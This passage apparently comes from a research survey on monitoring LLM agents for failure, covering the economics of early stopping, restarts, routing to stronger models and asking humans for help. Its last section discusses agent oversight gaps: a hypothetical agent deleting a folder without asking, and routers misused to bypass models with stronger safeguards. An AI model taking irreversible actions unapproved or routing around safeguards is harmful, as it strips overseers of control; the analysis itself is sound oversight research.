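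If 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, each solved task costs $1.67. A monitor that costs $2 in total might save $12 by stopping some runs early, including three that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task would then fall to $90 / 57 = $1.58. If the same monitor cost $8, it would be $96 / 57 = $1.68, slightly more than with no monitor.

How much early stopping can save depends on the share of spending that goes to failing runs. Suppose a monitor stops 30% of failing runs and 5% of successful ones, each with half of its cost still unspent. If failing runs account for 40% of spending, stopping avoids 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7.5% of it. Stopping also loses 5% of the successes, so only the remaining 2.5% is available to pay for the monitor. If the agent improves until failing runs account for only 20% of spending, stopping avoids just 5%, and even a free monitor would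 not lower the cost per success. By the same calculation, FailFast's token savings of 14.6% to 20.4% at a 5% false-stop target leave roughly 10% to 15% of the budget for monitoring.

Using cost per solved task also means treating a lost success as worth no more than the average cost of a solved task. If it is worth v times that much, stopping is worthwhile only if g − m > v × r. In the first example, the net saving is 10% and the false-stop rate is 5%, so v must be below 2. An operator with an endless supply of similar tasks can spend the savings on new ones, so v is close to 1, but it may be far higher for a company that needs a particular bug fixed.

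### A small monitor compared with frontier judges

*StopLoss* applies the break-even rule to coding agents. Its monitor averages the failure scores of five fine-tuned copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers also built versions from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a seven-billion-parameter coding model.

The training data came from GPT-5.6 agents attempting 4,867 SWE-rebench tasks. Every three-step window from a failed run got the label "abort". Windows from successful runs got "continue", or "deliver" near the end. The failure score is the probability of "abort" among the three labels, so each copy needs only one forward pass per check. The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and stops it the first time the score reaches the threshold.

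The test agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran on SWE-bench Verified and on Python tasks from three repositories in SWE-bench Pro. Three GPT models judged Luna's runs and three Claude models judged Sonnet's, using the same three-step windows. Each judge reasoned about the window before it output a probability of failure. Every method had its own threshold, set on successful runs to stop at most 5% of them.

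The table covers 425 Verified tasks and 213 Pro tasks per agent, but the AUROC also includes tasks that the stopping test left out.

| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | AUROC | Successes kept | Failures caught | Monitoring bill | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | Trained monitor | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 91.8% | 20.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
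| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 89.5% | 24.4% | $12.90 | +38.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | 90.8% | 14.3% | $4.18 | +8.4% |
| Verified, Sonnet | Trained monitor | 0.561 | 100.0% | 0.0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.602 | 99.1% | 0.0% | $37.07 | +11.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.602 | 97.5% | 3.0% | $37.97 | +10.3% |
| Pro, Luna | Trained monitor | 0.614 | 72.2% | 43.5% | $0.20 | −24.2% |
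| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | 86.8% | 29.0% | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 79.2% | 27.5% | $6.44 | +24.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.639 | 87.5% | 14.5% | $2.03 | 0.0% |
| Pro, Sonnet | Trained monitor | 0.579 | 91.6% | 19.8% | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | 95.3% | 31.1% | $34.59 | −26.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.614 | 97.2% | 15.1% | $23.98 | −17.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.598 | 83.2% | 23.6% | $19.84 | −29.0% |

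The trained monitor had a lower cost per solved task than every judge in all four settings, mainly because each of its checks costs only about $0.0002. The judges' checks cost 8 to 326 times as much. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Luna's 425 complete runs on Verified cost more than the runs themselves, which cost $28.44.

The monitor's own savings are less certain. On Verified with Luna, the 4.5% saving depends on only nine stopped runs out of 425, three of which would have succeeded. On Verified with Sonnet, no run reached the threshold, so the monitor stopped none of the 99 failing runs and only added cost. The Qwen3 version stopped two of them and lowered the cost per solved task by 1.1%.

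On Pro with Luna, the monitor stopped 70 runs, 40 of which would have succeeded. Its threshold, chosen on SWE-rebench tasks, was meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but on Pro it stopped 27.8%. Successful runs were somewhat longer on Pro than on Verified (a median of 16 steps compared with 13), so the monitor had more chances to raise a false alarm. The change of tasks may also have shifted the scores.

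The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, because total spending fell by about 45%. By the rule with v, this trade is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than 1.6 times its average cost.

### Why the best judge lost money

Claude Opus 5 ranked Sonnet's runs on Verified better than any other monitor in the study. It caught about a third of the failures and avoided 16.0% of the spending on runs, at the price of 4.3% of the successes. With free checks, this would have lowered the cost per solved task by 12%. But the checks cost 44.9% of what the runs themselves cost:

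(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.35

With Opus 5, monitoring cost $127. To break even, it could have cost at most about $33, or 11.7% of the cost of the runs.

On Pro, Opus 5 saved more than it cost, because Sonnet's runs were more expensive there and each check cost a third as much. The trained monitor still had a lower cost per solved task, but it lost nine of 107 successes, compared with five for Opus 5. Opus 5 was the better choice if a solved task is worth more than about 1.7 times its average cost, although a difference of four runs is weak evidence.

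The ranking of methods also depends on prices. The trained monitor's cost includes only the GPU time spent on scoring, at $0.80 per hour. Scoring Luna's Verified runs took 33 minutes, and the saving would disappear if the operator had to pay for a little over two hours. The comparison also counts cached input at full price, though providers often discount it. With that discount, the runs would cost less, so stopping them early would save less.

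### Detecting failure or detecting expense

*StopLoss* uses one run per task for each agent, so its AUROC cannot separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of what happens during the run. It compares windows only with others at a similar level of spending, which reduces the influence of run length, but tasks at the same level of spending can still differ in difficulty.

The monitor may also save money partly by stopping expensive runs, whether or not they would fail. On Pro with Sonnet, it stopped 14% of the runs and cut spending by 36%, so the stopped runs would have cost at least two and a half times the average. Stopping an expensive run can lower the cost per solved task even if the run would have succeeded. A simple spending cap would also stop expensive runs, but the published comparison doesn't include one. It does rank runs by step count, which scored 0.471 to 0.528, but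 this is a weak test of a cap because comparing runs at similar spending removes most of the information in the step count.

The monitor still appears to have learned something from training beyond run length. At step 5, when all runs are equally long, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.65 in the four settings. For Luna's runs, the same model without training scored 0.49 on Verified and 0.45 on Pro. The trained monitor's scores are far below the within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 that stopping needed in the earlier budget experiment. But in that experiment the operator could save money by choosing easier tasks, whereas *StopLoss* compares stopping only with finishing every run.

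Three of Luna's runs on Verified show what the monitor responds to. It correctly stopped one at step 17, after a long investigation of nested sums in the algebra library SymPy, saving $0.225 of the run's $0.306 cost. It wrongly stopped another at step 20, when the agent kept trying to recover a stuck terminal. It failed to stop a third, in which the agent reported passing tests and prepared to submit a patch that turned out to be wrong.

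### Step and cost caps

A cap on the number of steps adds no computation, and for some agents it stops no run that would have succeeded. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 100 steps, and no run succeeded after step 60. A cap at step 60 would have saved up to 40 steps per run without losing a success. But this agent solved only 18.8% of the tasks, and a stronger one may still succeed after step 60.

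Tighter step caps save more but lose some successes. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a cap on two coding agents, each with two language models. They set the cap at the 25th percentile of step counts from earlier runs and raised it once, to the median, if an agent reached it. On average, costs fell by 41.4% and the share of solved tasks fell by 10.7 percentage points.

These agents solved about 65% of tasks without a cap, so the cap lost them roughly 17% of their successes. The break-even rule still favors the cap, because the cost per solved task fell by about 30%. But if a solved task is worth more than about 2.5 times the average cost per solved task, the lost successes outweigh the savings. Any learned monitor should have to beat a cap like this one, tuned to lose the same share of successes.

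### Token probabilities as a warning

AgentStop is meant for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed run drains the battery. Its features are the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the number of tokens written, and the overlap between neighboring steps, which can reveal a loop. The language model already produces all of these, so the monitor needs only a small set of decision trees. It decides once, at a fixed step such as step 5.

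For the 30-billion-parameter agents, the monitor's AUROC was 0.6 to 0.7 in the early steps. Stopping at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% on SWE-bench Verified while losing less than 5% of successes. The reduction was slightly above 20% on FRAMES, whose questions require several documents, and 25% on the simpler SimpleQA. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the monitor was no better than guessing because the token probabilities of successful and failed runs overlapped.

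These percentages are reductions in the energy used on failed runs, including runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. The coding agent used about 90% of its energy on failed runs, so an 18% cut is a large saving. On SimpleQA, the agent answered 86% of questions correctly, so a 25% cut applies to a much smaller part of its energy use. Pham and colleagues also found that stopping runs too readily can increase waste, because the energy already used on runs that would have succeeded is then lost.

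### Stopping when the work seems finished

A run can also waste money after it has solved the task. Guo and colleagues have the agent's own language model rate its confidence in the patch after each edit or test, and end the run when confidence is high enough. If an agent writes several patches, they also stop it from producing more when confidence in the latest one is very high or very low. To inform these ratings, they give the model a short summary of how the agent solved a similar past issue.

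Across three agents with two language models each, this reduced costs by 19% to 55%, and the share of solved tasks fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The researchers then removed each component in turn for one agent, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini, which solves 66.2% of tasks by itself. The last column is calculated from their results with the cost-per-solved-task formula.

| Version | Total cost | Share of tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
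|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | −28.2% | No change | −28% |
| Stopping without past experience | −58.9% | −10.4 points | −51% |
| Past experience without stopping | +3.1% | +0.4 points | +2% |

The savings come from stopping early, and past experience keeps the agent from stopping too soon. The version without past experience has the lowest cost per solved task, but it loses 16% of the successes. The complete method is better if a solved task is worth more than about twice its original average cost.

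The confidence ratings helped predict whether a patch would pass the tests, but they were far from reliable. Of the patches rated above 90 out of 100, between 64% and 93% passed, depending on the agent and model. Of those rated below 40, 9% to 14% passed.

### Asking the agent whether it can still finish

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs and, after each turn, asked the model that had produced the run to estimate how much more it would need to spend or to declare the task impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the puzzle game Sokoban, web-style search questions, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse business.

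Lin and colleagues report that stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models usually predicted failure late. In failed runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

These savings are hard to generalize to other settings. "Impossible" also covers runs that would finish but exceed the budget, so it doesn't only predict failure to finish. The largest savings, up to 91% of tokens, came from the warehouse, where the researchers chose the targets and budgets so that half the runs would count as failures. On SWE-bench, savings ranged from 7% for Qwen3 to 51% for Gemini, with no false alarms among 512 sampled prefixes per model.

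The published false-alarm rates of 2.2% to 6.6% are probably too low, and they count prefixes rather than runs. For Qwen3 on Sokoban, the rate is based on 1,038 supposedly successful prefixes, but the model solved only about 9 of 128 puzzles (7%), in about 11 turns each. That count therefore seems to include prefixes from failed runs.

The savings also leave out the tokens used for the estimates. The model has to answer a question after every turn, even in successful runs, and the Opus 5 example shows that this overhead can exceed the savings. Reusing the already processed history would reduce the overhead, but a fair comparison would still subtract what remains.

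### Stopping benchmark runs early

Developers who test an agent on a benchmark need only its score, so they can stop a run as soon as its outcome is predictable. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one set of decision trees to predict success and another to predict failure. When either reaches a set confidence, the run ends and the prediction is recorded as the result. The developer loses nothing by stopping a run that is correctly predicted to succeed, but a user who needed the patch would not get it.

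The predictors learn from other agents' runs on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, at a confidence threshold of 0.95, they stopped about 35% of runs and were correct on about 95% of them. This cut the number of steps by 26% and changed the agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. For comparison, a score of 65% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points from sampling alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 cut steps by 63% but changed the scores by an average of 4.1 points.

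On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, the method saved 25% of steps when the training data excluded the tested agent's language model, and 18% when the data excluded the agent's scaffold. It saved 23% on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. The Toolathlon savings came from stopping runs that were predicted to fail, because the success predictor's confidence was almost never high enough to stop a run. On TerminalBench, stopping runs that were predicted to succeed contributed less than one percentage point of the 25% saving, but five points of the 18%. Only 69% of the predicted successes in the scaffold test were correct.

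The predictors have information about the tasks that an operator with new work wouldn't have. Their training data include which tasks other agents failed, and on SWE-bench they can also compare the agent's edits with the reference solution. Removing the reference features reduced the savings only from 26.0% to 24.7% of steps. Other agents' results probably matter more, since the released predictor had a high pooled AUROC before the agent had done anything but was near chance within tasks.

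This reliance on past agents could be a problem for an agent that solves tasks the others could not. With the failure predictor alone, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points across the 37 TerminalBench agents when the predictor had not been trained on their language models. Two of the three highest-ranked agents lost 3.6 and 4.6 points. Stronger agents have more successes to lose, and these errors matter most when a developer wants to know whether a new agent is better than the old ones.

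### Why recorded runs can test stopping but not retries

Most of these results come from replaying recorded runs. This method suits pure stopping because a decision to stop at step 10 doesn't change the first ten steps. The record shows the resources used before and after that point and whether the run succeeded without being stopped, so researchers can test any number of monitors and thresholds without running the agent again. Pham and colleagues ran their agents once per task and calculated the energy use of every stopping rule from that record.

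Replay assumes that the monitor doesn't affect the agent, for instance by delaying it until a time limit expires. It also leaves out the cleanup of half-finished work. Testing a method that changes what the agent reads, such as by adding past experience as Guo and colleagues do, requires new runs.

Evaluating a retry also requires new data, because the record of the first run doesn't show whether a second would succeed. Suppose a failing run would have cost $1.00 and the monitor stops it after $0.20. Replay correctly shows a saving of $0.80, but if the operator then pays $1.00 for a second attempt, the total is $1.20. The agent's average success rate probably overestimates the chance that the second attempt will succeed, because a monitor that partly detects hard tasks will flag tasks that the agent is also likely to fail on a retry.

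If each task has several recorded runs, as in the earlier budget experiment, a simulation can use another run as the fresh start. But these runs would not show what the agent does when it restarts with its earlier patch or a warning about its mistake.

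## What to do after an alarm: restart, correct or hand over

When a run is flagged, an operator can warn the agent, restart it, switch to a stronger model or ask a person for help. Accurate failure prediction doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the outcome also depends on how the response changes the flagged runs, including those that would have succeeded without it.

### Recoveries and disruptions

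A response *recovers* a run if the run would have failed and now succeeds. It *disrupts* a run if the run would have succeeded and now fails. Let p be the share of runs that fail without any response. The critic flags a share R of these failures and a share f of the successes. If the response recovers a share ρ of the flagged failures and disrupts a share δ of the flagged successes, then

change in success rate = p·R·ρ − (1 − p)·f·δ

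Responding to alarms helps only if it recovers more runs that would have failed than it disrupts runs that would have succeeded. The same critic can therefore help one agent and harm another, depending on how often each agent fails. Suppose the critic flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes, and a warning recovers 25% of the flagged failures but disrupts half of the flagged successes. Warnings then raise the success rate only for agents that would otherwise fail more than a third of their tasks.

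| Per 100 tasks | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged failures | 48 | 16 |
| Recovered | 12 | 4 |
| Flagged successes | 8 | 16 |
| Disrupted | 4 | 8 |
| Net change in solved tasks | +8 | −4 |

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form, where r = R·ρ is the recovery rate over all failures and d = f·δ is the disruption rate over all successes. Intervention helps if p > d / (r + d). In the example, r is 0.20 and d is 0.10, so intervention helps only if the agent fails on more than a third of its tasks.

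### An intervention that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic on 7,636 steps from HotpotQA and GAIA runs, each labeled with its run's final outcome. They then used it to trigger interventions in live runs by three agents. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

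The researchers tested both responses with and without recalibrated scores, making four versions. The table gives success rates in percent, first without the critic and then as the range over the four versions. The AUROC comes from held-out HotpotQA and GAIA tasks. The critic was not trained on ALFWorld.

| Agent | AUROC | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0 → 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 |
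| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3 → 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0 → 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

No version beat the unassisted agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, despite an overall AUROC of 0.936. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed anyway.

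All the disruptions occurred when the critic intervened in the first two steps of a run that was about to succeed. In one case, the agent already knew which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic's first alarm prompted it to search, the search triggered another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

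The study is evidence that intervention can do damage, but weaker evidence that accurate prediction doesn't help, because the critic was probably much less accurate in live use than its AUROC suggests. The AUROC pools samples from only 21 test tasks, so it may largely reflect task difficulty. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs, the critic intervened three or more times on 78 tasks, although Qwen solved 58 of the 100 without it. So at least 36 of those 58 (62%) had repeated false alarms. Intervening equally often but at random steps gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the steps.

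Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from perfect prediction by counting only interventions in runs that would have failed. On HotpotQA, the estimated gain in success was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains are small because undoing one action recovered only 11% to 18% of failures, and a response that recovered more would increase them. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, but that requires a second run and a perfect selector, which doesn't exist. When they used their critic to choose between runs with different outcomes, it chose correctly on seven of 11 tasks for GLM and two of eight for Qwen.

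### A pilot before deployment

One proposal is to run a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention. The operator estimates the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d, and deploys the intervention only if p exceeds d / (r + d) by a safety margin. On ALFWorld, a 50-task pilot with Qwen gave a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82%, which correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks.

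But that pilot's result could be due to chance. Its published rates are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, including 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. If the intervention had no net effect, a split at least this favorable would occur about 11% of the time. If outcomes with and without the intervention differ on 20% of tasks, a 50-task pilot has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but detecting a loss of three points would take about 850 tasks.

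Some differences between paired runs are also due to chance. If an agent solves every task half the time, two runs without any critic will have different outcomes on half of the tasks, which would look like recovery and disruption rates of 50%. The net change is still correct on average, but the separate rates are inflated. Running the unassisted agent twice would show how much of each rate is due to chance.

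The condition is arithmetic, so it always fits the results used to calculate r and d. It makes a prediction only when an operator applies those rates to new tasks, where they may not hold. With rates pooled over HotpotQA and GAIA, GLM's break-even failure rate is 38%. GLM failed on 66% of GAIA tasks, so the intervention should have helped there, but all four versions lowered its success rate. The pooled counts also show 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions for GLM, which is hard to reconcile with the losses in the main results.

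### Advice compared with a restart

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* compares several responses, including advice and restarts, on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five runs per task. The advice comes from SWE-PRM, a method that Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which a stronger language model reads the run and sends feedback based on a list of typical errors. The comparison reproduces SWE-PRM with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser. Each agent's own FailFast monitor triggers the restarts. A *cold restart* keeps nothing from the stopped run, while RestartSmart offers the new run the earlier code edits.

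The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for a monitor with a 10% false-stop target and the second for one with a 25% target.

| Agent | No intervention | SWE-PRM advice | Cold restart | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2 | 52.4 | 50.8 / 49.8 | 52.2 / 52.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2 | 63.0 | 64.0 / 63.6 | 65.2 / 65.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6 | 63.4 | 67.2 / 66.8 | 69.8 / 71.8 |

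Advice helped the weakest agent by 4.2 points and hurt the strongest by 3.2. The researchers conclude that advice from a much stronger model helps a weak agent but disrupts the reasoning of a capable one. The recovery condition suggests a second reason, that a stronger agent has fewer failures to recover and more successes to disrupt. The adviser, a 2025 model, may also have had little useful advice for the newest agent. The advice cost $0.12 to $0.15 per task.

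Specific advice isn't always better than a generic warning. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without intervention. MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Advice has worked better at Meta, where a system described in *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) checks a coding agent for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. The system runs in parallel with the agent and adds a correction to the agent's context when it finds a problem. In a 15-day randomized test on live traffic, it significantly reduced tool failures, token use and how often engineers had to step in.

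The system's reported recovery rate after a single correction is 91%, but recovery is a much weaker standard than solving the task. A language-model judge counted a run as recovered if the specific misbehavior stopped and the agent made clear progress in the next 15 steps. Some agents would have stopped misbehaving without help. Manual checks also found that only 86% of the judge's reported recoveries were genuine, which would put the true rate between 78% and 87%.

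### What a restart should keep

At the 25% target, the published rates for Qwen3.6-27B imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. A cold restart recovered 23 of the failures and lost 22 of the successes, a net gain of one run. RestartSmart recovered 33 and lost seven, a net gain of 26. Of its 25-run advantage over the cold restart, 15 runs came from losing fewer successes and ten from recovering more failures.

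The cold restart's result is about what we would expect if the monitor's alarms depended only on the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent solves a flagged task with probability s. The chance that the original run would have failed and the restart succeeds is (1 − s)s. The chance of the reverse is the same, so recoveries and disruptions cancel out on average. A cold restart by the same agent therefore helps only if the alarm also reflects something about the run besides the task's difficulty. The counts are small enough that a true gain of two or three points is still possible, and the gains for the other two agents were somewhat larger.

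RestartSmart works as follows:

1. After the alarm, it lets the original agent finish its current series of edits, until five steps pass without another edit.
2. It saves the combined changes to existing files as a patch.
3. A new run starts with a fresh step budget and without the earlier conversation.
4. The new agent can inspect, apply or remove the patch, which is off at the start and labeled as unverified.

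The researchers chose a patch over a written summary because summaries tended to lock the new agent into the old reasoning. They also waited for the edits to settle before saving the patch. When they saved it immediately at the alarm instead, the restart failed on 18.8% of the runs that would have succeeded if they had not been stopped, up from 8.8%. If the original agent was about to succeed, the settled patch may already contain most of the solution, so part of the benefit comes from not stopping the run immediately.

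RestartSmart used 44% more tokens than running Qwen3.6-27B once per task at the 25% target, after subtracting the savings from early stopping. The cold restart used 18% more. Each additional task that RestartSmart solved therefore took about as many tokens as 8.4 average runs, compared with 1.5 runs per solved task without intervention. An operator would pay for this only on tasks worth much more than their average cost.

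These tests used coding tasks, where a new run can start from a clean copy of the repository. On live services, a restart, like a Monte Carlo continuation, can repeat side effects such as purchases, so the operator first has to check what the stopped run changed outside its own environment.

### Switching to a stronger model

Knowing only that a task is hard can be enough to justify handing it to a stronger model. If the first agent solves a task 10% of the time and the stronger model solves it 60% of the time, switching raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points compared with another attempt by the first agent. If neither model can solve the task, switching only adds cost.

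In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let an inexpensive model work on a coding task for up to four turns. A seven-billion-parameter critic then estimates how likely that model is to succeed. If the estimate is too low, Gemini 3 Pro takes over, starting from the original task description without the first model's reasoning, which could lead it into the same mistakes.

The table compares a critic given only the task with one also given the first three turns. The routing score summarizes the trade-off between cost and solved tasks. A score of 1 would mean achieving Gemini's success rate at the cheap model's cost.

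| First model | Critic reads | AUROC | Routing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Task only | 0.613 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5 mini | Task and three turns | 0.586 | 0.694 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Task only | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Task and three turns | 0.603 | 0.750 |

Routing can improve even when the AUROC falls slightly, as it did here, because the AUROC measures how well the first model's failures are predicted, while routing depends on whether the second model would do better. But the test had only 100 held-out tasks, and DeepSeek and Gemini differ by only about eight tasks per 100 over the full benchmark (62.4% and 70.4% solved), so a single task can noticeably change the score. On a second test set from other repositories, reading the turns lowered GPT-5 mini's routing score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547.

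Son and colleagues prove that additional information never makes an optimal router worse, but a learned router can still use it badly. They report costs of about $0.03 per task for GPT-5 mini and $0.78 for Gemini, so stopping GPT-5 mini early saves almost nothing. The operator could instead let it finish and have a critic judge the completed patch, which is usually easier than predicting success after three turns. The published comparison doesn't include this option.

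A stronger model can also take over for a single step. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a small local model proposes each action and passes the decision to a larger model if it assigned its own action a low probability. The larger model receives the full history, so it can continue from a changed environment, but it also inherits earlier mistakes. The trigger measures uncertainty about one action, not the chance of completing the task. The method builds on *ReDAct* (2026), which uses uncertainty about the action because this identified wrong steps in ALFWorld better than uncertainty about the reasoning did.

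Farzaneh and Simeone use Learn-then-Test to choose settings that keep the task success rate above a minimum and the share of steps deferred to a larger model below a limit, with 90% confidence. They also stop the small model's reasoning once its intended action is stable, because longer reasoning can make it overconfident and prevent useful deferrals. In a simulated household task, this cut reasoning tokens by 64% while meeting both requirements. The requirements were fairly loose, since the larger model could decide up to 70% of steps. If no setting passes the tests, the agent never defers, which meets the limit on deferrals but not the minimum success rate.

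### When to ask a person

A person's time is limited, so a low predicted chance of success isn't a sufficient reason to ask for help. Let V be the agent's chance of completing the task from its present state, H the chance if a person helps from that state, L the loss if the task fails, and c the cost of asking. The operator should ask if

(H − V) × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that help would avert. The cost includes the interruption and the time the person needs to understand the situation. If the person can answer only two questions a day, the operator should choose the two with the largest net benefit:

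| Task | Agent's chance (V) | Chance with help (H) | Loss (L) | Cost of asking (c) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report with missing source data | 0.10 | 0.30 | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| Customer refund | 0.40 | 0.90 | $100 | $10 | $40 |
| Data migration, not yet started | 0.55 | 0.95 | $200 | $20 | $60 |
| Contract about to go to a client | 0.70 | 0.95 | $400 | $10 | $90 |

Asking a person about the contract and the migration gives the largest total benefit, $150. An alarm set at a success probability of 0.50 would instead flag the report and the refund, for a total of $45. The report has the lowest chance of success, but a person can do little about the missing data.

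In practice, tasks arrive one at a time, so the operator has to decide whether to use a question on each task before seeing the later ones. A simple approach is to set a minimum net benefit, such as $50 here, based on what the second-best question was worth on earlier days. The minimum should fall toward the end of the day if questions remain, because unused questions have no value.

The state of the task at handover affects every number except the loss. If the agent gets stuck halfway through the migration, its chance of success falls to 0.30, but the person has to find out which records have already moved, which lowers the chance of success with help to 0.75 and raises the cost of help to $50. The net benefit is 0.45 × $200 − $50 = $40, compared with $60 before the migration began. Waiting for a more certain alarm can therefore make help less valuable. The person should receive a list of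 completed and pending actions compiled from the system's records, because the agent's account may be wrong.

No study with real people appears to have tested a success critic that decides when a language-model agent should hand over its task. The closest evidence on web agents comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent and trained a model to predict when the user would step in. In a later user study, people rated an agent with such a model 36.8% more useful.

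That model predicts the user's behavior rather than failure. People stepped in to correct errors, but also to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. A critic that reads only the run cannot detect such preferences. Users also differed in how often they intervened and whether they gave control back, so being asked probably burdens some users more than others.

Robot studies come closer to the asking rule. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested, with real participants, a robot that predicted both its chance of recovering alone and how helpful the person would be. The robot mostly asked when it was unlikely to recover alone, and in those cases it was more likely to ask the more helpful it expected the person to be. Participants still found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and another task. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot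 Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) also estimates how likely the person is to agree to help. Overestimating this leads to too many requests, while underestimating it makes the robot rely on its weaker skills.

A simpler rule is to ask for help after a set number of failed attempts, as a Minecraft agent does in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026). A higher limit saved human time but risked more failures on hard tasks. For crafting a stone pickaxe, the human time needed leveled off at about 50 to 60 seconds because the agent lacked knowledge it couldn't acquire alone.

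### Harmful runs that succeed

None of these rules is a safety control, because a critic trained on task success does not measure harm that the final check ignores. Suppose an agent has to free space on a server and is about to delete a large folder. Deleting it will complete the task, so the critic correctly predicts a success probability of 0.95. If there is a 2% chance that the folder contains the only copy of data worth $10,000, the expected harm is $200. The asking rule leaves this harm out. If a person would succeed 99% of the time and failing to free the space would cost $100, the rule values asking at only $4. If asking costs $10, the agent would delete the folder without asking.

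Low predicted success also doesn't show that the next action is dangerous. An agent that keeps reading the same file is unlikely to succeed but does no harm. Using the success critic as a safety alarm would therefore waste a person's attention on harmless runs and miss dangerous ones.

Irreversible actions need their own trigger, based on the action and its possible harm. Since the probability of harm is hard to estimate, a reasonable start is a fixed list of actions such as payments, deletions, outgoing messages and changes to access rights. The check has to finish before the action runs, because a monitor that works in parallel, like the one at Meta, may respond too late. Approvals for these actions shouldn't count toward the daily limit on questions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should hold it.

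Evaluations also need to measure safety separately from task completion. *HAS-Bench* (2026) does this on 35 tasks that require human authorization, counting a run as safe only if the agent takes no protected action without approval. Son and colleagues warn that someone could misuse a router like theirs, which chooses between models, to bypass models with stronger safeguards. They suggest including the safety of the task in the routing decision.
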